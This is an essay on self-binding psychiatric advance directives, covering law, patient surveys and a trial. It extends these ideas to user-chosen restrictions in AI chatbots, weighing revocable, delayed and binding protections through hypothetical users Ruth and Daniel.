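In a self-binding directive, a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment in a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, identifies two differences from an ordinary advance directive. First, the patient agrees to compulsion and cannot revoke that agreement during the kind of crisis it covers. Second, the patient draws up the directive with the treatment team, and a team member also signs it.

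Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, explain why someone might want an advance directive that allows treatment against their later wishes. A person who knows that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may prefer to let people they trust enforce treatment, even though that can be traumatic. The directive can list personal warning signs so that doctors step in earlier than the usual legal criteria would allow. A relative can also show the person what they wrote and persuade them to accept help without force.

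The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008. Since January 2020 they have come under a new law on compulsory care, which allows treatment at home as well as in hospital. According to Scholten and colleagues, the patient must be at least 16 and have capacity, as assessed by an independent physician. The patient and a clinician write down when compulsory care should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop.

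Even then, a judge must decide whether to authorise compulsory care, after an independent psychiatrist examines the patient and a public prosecutor petitions the court. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that the law respects a competent patient's objections unless the patient's life is in danger or they pose a serious risk to others. Restoring autonomy is also a legal purpose of compulsory care. But authorisation based on a directive can take more than four weeks, and by then Ruth might have signed the lease and spent the loan. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a Dutch interview study with the same main title as the comparison by Scholten and colleagues, reports that few people complete a directive and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one.

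A 2023 comparison by Scholten and colleagues found less legal support in the other two jurisdictions. German law makes advance directives binding but does not let patients use them to set their own conditions for forced treatment. England and Wales had no specific provisions. A patient could ask in writing to be assessed when certain symptoms appeared, but two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that admission was necessary.

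Patients and professionals in all three countries worried mostly about practical matters and seldom raised Parfit's kind of doubt. They worried that a relative might pressure the person writing the directive, that staff might not find it in a crisis, or that it might be out of date. Like the philosophers, they saw a difficulty in early illness, when a person can show every warning sign on their list and still have capacity. Scholten and colleagues hold that clinicians may not override a refusal in that case.

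### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey of the people most affected. It covers 932 people with bipolar disorder, reached through the charity Bipolar UK in late 2017. When asked whether it was a good idea for a person's advance plan to be respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, 77% answered definitely or probably yes, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

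The researchers then examined the reasons that 565 of the participants gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a distinct shift rather than a gradual change, which fits poorly with the argument from degrees of competence. They seemed to want others to step in once they had lost the ability to decide, not when they had only become somewhat worse at it.

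Sixty-five of the 565 rejected the idea. About half (33) had practical concerns, such as that they might change their mind while well and forget to update the plan. Twenty-six thought their judgement when unwell was still valid, and 26 saw a threat to their rights or dignity (some gave more than one reason). One person wrote that mania made them happy and productive, that they did far more damage when depressed, and that a psychiatrist would never accept this. Another had a controlling family and feared being committed to a plan forever. A few instead wanted doctors to be free to ignore a plan that turned out to be harmful.

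These percentages probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only 5.6% of those on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question opened with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one. Of the 565 respondents, 87% were white British and 71% were women. They were not choosing under an actual law or with a document in front of them. Most were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly shows that people who are well think their well selves should decide. That is useful evidence, particularly because a third of the 565 had been detained at least once and knew what they might be agreeing to, but it can't settle whether the later self has a claim of its own.

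Some human rights bodies would reject self-binding altogether. Gergel and colleagues report that the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning but wants to abolish capacity assessment and involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues reply that campaigners should also listen to patients who ask for involuntary treatment. But the 77% who want to bind themselves can't consent for the 10% who don't, so their support is a reason to offer self-binding but not a reason to impose it.

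### Do advance plans reduce compulsory admission?

Trials suggest that advance statements can reduce compulsory admissions, but most of the plans tested stated preferences without binding anyone to accept treatment. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 analysis of five trials in which advance statements lowered the risk of compulsory admission by 25%.

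Their own trial, in three French cities, followed 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been admitted against their will in the past year. The researchers offered half of them, chosen at random, help with writing a directive. The help came from peer workers, who have experienced mental illness themselves and are trained to support others. Over the next year, 27.0% of the group offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the others. The share admitted at all, voluntarily or not, differed much less (35.7% and 39.9%), and chance could explain that gap. In the group offered help, 17 of the 70 people admitted went in only voluntarily, while none of the 79 admitted in the comparison group did. So part of the benefit may have been that people accepted admission instead of having it forced on them.

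The documents themselves may account for little of the benefit. Of the 196 people offered help with a directive, only 107 completed one and only 29 used it in a crisis. Working through past crises with a peer may have helped more than having a clinician read the directive later. Everyone involved also knew who was in which group, which could have influenced admission decisions.

Other results are less favourable. *Advance decision-making in mental health*, a paper on legal reform in England and Wales, reports that reviews of the same trials have reached different conclusions, and that two larger studies found no overall reduction in compulsory treatment. In research settings, only about 30% to 50% of eligible people accept the offer to make such a document.

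This gives Ruth a reason to write a plan with someone she trusts. It is not evidence that her restrictions should be impossible to lift, because participants in the French trial benefited from directives that had no self-binding clause.

### What digital directives leave open

In 2024, Pendse and colleagues proposed a digital psychiatric advance directive that would hold a person's contacts, legal proxies and treatment plans on their phone, where health providers could open it in a crisis. It would also record what data the person allows apps to collect. Consent must be voluntary, informed, specific and reversible, and asking for it must not burden the person.

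A right to reverse consent works well for data. If Ruth withdraws her consent in June and regrets it in September, she can give it again. But a right to reverse a directive about care at any moment would defeat its purpose, because she would use it during the crisis. Pendse and colleagues explain how to revoke consent to data collection, but when they describe the directive, they don't explain whether a person in crisis may also revoke the treatment plan or the choice of proxy. A strict reading of their conditions would rule out self-binding. A looser reading might treat a reversal during mania as neither informed nor fully voluntary, but somebody would still have to judge her capacity.

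The directive for chatbots that Pendse and colleagues described in 2025 has a similar gap. Suppose Ruth uses it to list grand plans as a warning sign and to ask for extra reality-checking when she writes about them. In June the assistant questions her shop, and she tells it to stop. The proposal has no rule for deciding whether this is a reasonable complaint about an annoying feature or the behaviour she warned about.

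The simplest fix is to ask each user one more question while they are well: "If you ask me to ignore this safeguard during a crisis, what should I do?" The choices might be to lift the safeguard at once, to keep it until the next afternoon, or to ask a named supporter. The assistant should show the user's answer whenever it acts on it, so that Ruth knows whose instruction it is following.

### Refusing a conversation and forcing treatment

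A topic restriction limits Ruth's freedom much less than compulsory care would. Nobody detains her, gives her medication or enters her home. She can still go to the bank, ring an estate agent or use another chatbot. Declining to help her is also easier to justify than forcing something on her, because she has no general right to a company's help with her lease.

This should make it easier to justify acting on an earlier choice. Clinicians may not override a competent patient's refusal just because early warning signs have appeared. Keeping a spending restriction on for a few more days when those signs appear seems acceptable if Ruth asked for it, because a mistake would do her so little harm. Standing and Lawlor's argument is therefore more persuasive when applied to her assistant than to a hospital.

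However, conversation has value in itself, so a refusal can take away more than information. A hospital that detains someone also has to look after them, whereas an assistant that refuses to discuss a subject may offer nothing in its place. Pendse and colleagues (2025) discuss interview studies in which some users felt shocked and rejected when automated limits cut them off. If a chatbot is someone's only mental health support, the restriction might leave them with none.

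A restriction on help with an action is also generally easier to defend than one on a whole subject. Ruth can talk about her hopes for the shop without the assistant drafting a loan application, but Daniel can hardly talk about this week without mentioning death. He would have done better to bar only the kind of brooding that harmed him and leave room for mourning.

### What each protection asks a person to give up

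| Protection | Ruth, becoming manic | Daniel, grieving | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely revocable | The restriction comes off when she asks | He can talk tonight | Protection at the moment they wanted it for |
| Slowed by a day | It holds overnight, but comes off if she confirms the next afternoon | He has to wait a day | Immediate control |
| Binding for a set term | It holds through the episode, if the term is long enough | He must wait for the term to end or persuade someone | The power to change their mind, and some trust in whoever decides on exceptions |

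A protection that people can revoke at any time fully respects the later choice and can still help, because a reminder of what Ruth wanted in spring may be enough. A protection that ends only after a delay restricts people so little that justifying it requires no theory of personal identity and no finding about capacity. It should be the usual choice for topic restrictions. Even a day may be too long for Daniel, though, so the assistant should be willing to talk about his father and his grief immediately and withhold only the dangerous details.

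Binding protections need a much stronger case. Suppose that 100 people confirm their request after a day's wait, and that 60 are still in a crisis and 40 are well. A binding rule would hold all 100 to their earlier choice. If it prevents 10 units of harm for each of the 60, it does more good than harm as long as the harm to each of the 40 is less than 15 units. A ban on loan applications probably meets that condition, but a ban on talking about a parent's death might not. Anyone who thinks it wrong in itself to overrule a competent adult will still object on behalf of those 40, even if the rule does more good than harm overall. The best answer is that each of them agreed to this risk while well.

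That answer holds only if the agreement was a good one. A provider should offer binding terms only for narrow restrictions that last weeks rather than years, and only to people who have been through the same kind of crisis before. Ruth should write down the signs that trigger the restriction, such as three nights of little sleep, and the events that suspend it, such as a bereavement. Her sister can check for either with a phone call, which is far easier than judging capacity. If the signs are present and no such event has occurred, her sister may refuse to lift the restriction, because she is applying Ruth's own test. If the signs are absent, she should not refuse just because she dislikes the shop. The survey respondent who valued their mania should be free never to bind themselves.
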